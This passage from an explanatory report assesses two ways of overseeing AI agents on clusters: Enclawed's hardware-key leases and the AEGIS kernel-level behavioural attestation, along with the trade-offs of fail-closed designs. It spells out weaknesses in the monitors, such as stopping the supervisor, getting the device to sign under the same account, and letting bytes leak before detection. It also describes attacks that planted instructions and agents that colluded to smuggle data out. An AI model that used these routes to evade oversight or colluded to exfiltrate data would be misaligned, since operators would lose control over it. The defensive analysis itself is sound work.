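The eleven attacks, the speed test and a disconnection test used hardware keys for the job's processes. In the disconnection test, Metere disconnected the only device, and the supervisors then killed all 16 processes, the first within 0.3 seconds. To simulate removing one process's device while leaving the others, he deleted a file that stood in for it. The agent experiments, including the 24 denied launches, and a test of adding coordinators used software keys.

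The device protects less than the paper's summary suggests. Metere claims there that a compromised host can forge none of the signed messages, but in his discussion of limits he accepts that any program under the same user account can ask the device to sign. The device doesn't prevent this misuse, but it makes it visible by logging every request and signing the log once a second, so the host can't later hide what it requested. The status "clean" also describes only the device, not the software around it, so an intruder who leaves the device alone could keep sending clean heartbeats.

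The supervisor has a similar weakness, because it runs under the same account as the job. Someone with that account or administrator rights can stop the supervisor and leave the job running. The coordinators will detect that the lease has lapsed, but a simulation can keep calculating without one. A lease restricts such a host only where another party, such as a storage service, refuses to act without it.

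An intruder on the gateway controls the gate and has the operator's credentials, so they might submit a job directly to the cluster. Metere relies on other Enclawed controls to handle launches made outside the agent's normal command tool. The threat model includes a takeover of the gateway, but none of the published attacks involves one. The tests also ran the coordinators and the job on one computer, so they show how the protocol handles lying coordinators but not how it would perform across separate hosts.

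Metere works for Enclawed, Inc., which sells the device and keeps the operator's monitoring software proprietary. The core software and most of the tests are public, so others could repeat those tests, but no outside evaluation appears to have been published. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026) made an earlier comparison, but it used Metere's own test software and isn't an outside evaluation.

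### Attesting an agent's behaviour on a cluster

Enclawed controls which processes may run but doesn't examine what they do. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called AEGIS that does. Unlike remote attestation, which reports the code a machine loaded, AEGIS reports what an agent did.

The cluster's operator runs a monitoring program on every machine. The monitor uses probes in the operating system's kernel to record which files the agent opens, how much data it reads and writes, where it connects and which programs it starts. Once a second, the monitor signs this evidence and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with a signed profile of what the job may do. Depending on the violation, the verifier can have the job slowed, cut off from shared files, suspended or ended. The verifier also compares agents with each other, because one might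 leave secret data in a shared folder for another to send out.

The team tested four kinds of attack on one 256-core machine. The attackers planted instructions in shared data, a temporary folder or a tool, or used several agents to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of about half a second. That delay mainly reflects the experiment's design, since each attack began halfway through a one-second interval. In a separate simulation, 42 harmless actions produced no false alarms. Without a list of known malicious phrases, however, AEGIS missed one of the four simulated attacks.

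AEGIS detects violations after they begin. In the tests, between 50 and 519 bytes typically left the machine before detection, which is enough for a password. Li and colleagues also assume that the operating-system core, monitor and job scheduler are honest. The signature on the evidence shows that the operator's own monitor produced it, so a dishonest operator could sign a false account. AEGIS therefore suits a university that is worried about its users' agents, but it doesn't protect those users from a dishonest university. On the firm's rented server, AEGIS could report a connection to the supplier but not whether the encrypted order was for six reams or sixty.

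### The cost of refusing by default

A fail-closed system refuses to act when it can't reach the people or machines that must approve. This favors safety over liveness, so honest faults can stop the agent too. In one of Metere's trials, about 28 processes tried to renew their leases through a single device at the same time. The device couldn't sign fast enough, and eight processes paused for about a second.

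The number of coordinators affects how often this happens. Suppose each is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others:

| Coordinators | Approvals needed | Expected time without approval per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | About 174 hours |
| 3 | 3 | About 260 hours |
| 4 | 3 | About 5 hours |

Deliberate refusal is harder to plan for. The rented server could always switch off the purchasing agent, so a fail-closed rule gives it little new power over that agent. The coordinators do gain power, because they can stop agents on other people's machines. If there are only two coordinators, either can do this alone. In Metere's test, two of four did it by withholding their votes. Withholding a vote doesn't prove that a coordinator lied, so the system had no evidence to justify evicting them and had to wait for an operator.

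Stopping an agent can cause harm. A malicious host could block a trading agent's approvals just before its shares fell in price, so that the agent couldn't sell. Enclawed lets an agent take reversible actions without a lease, but a sale at a bad price and a missed sale can both be irreversible. The owner has to decide in advance which actions to allow when approvals stop.

The firm could lower the purchasing agent's spending limit when the lease lapses instead of cutting it to zero. The payment provider might allow $100 a day while the bookkeeper's renewals arrive and $20 a day otherwise. A host that blocked her renewals could then waste at most $20 a day. That $20 would still buy two reams of paper at $7 each, enough to keep the printer running while she found out what was wrong.
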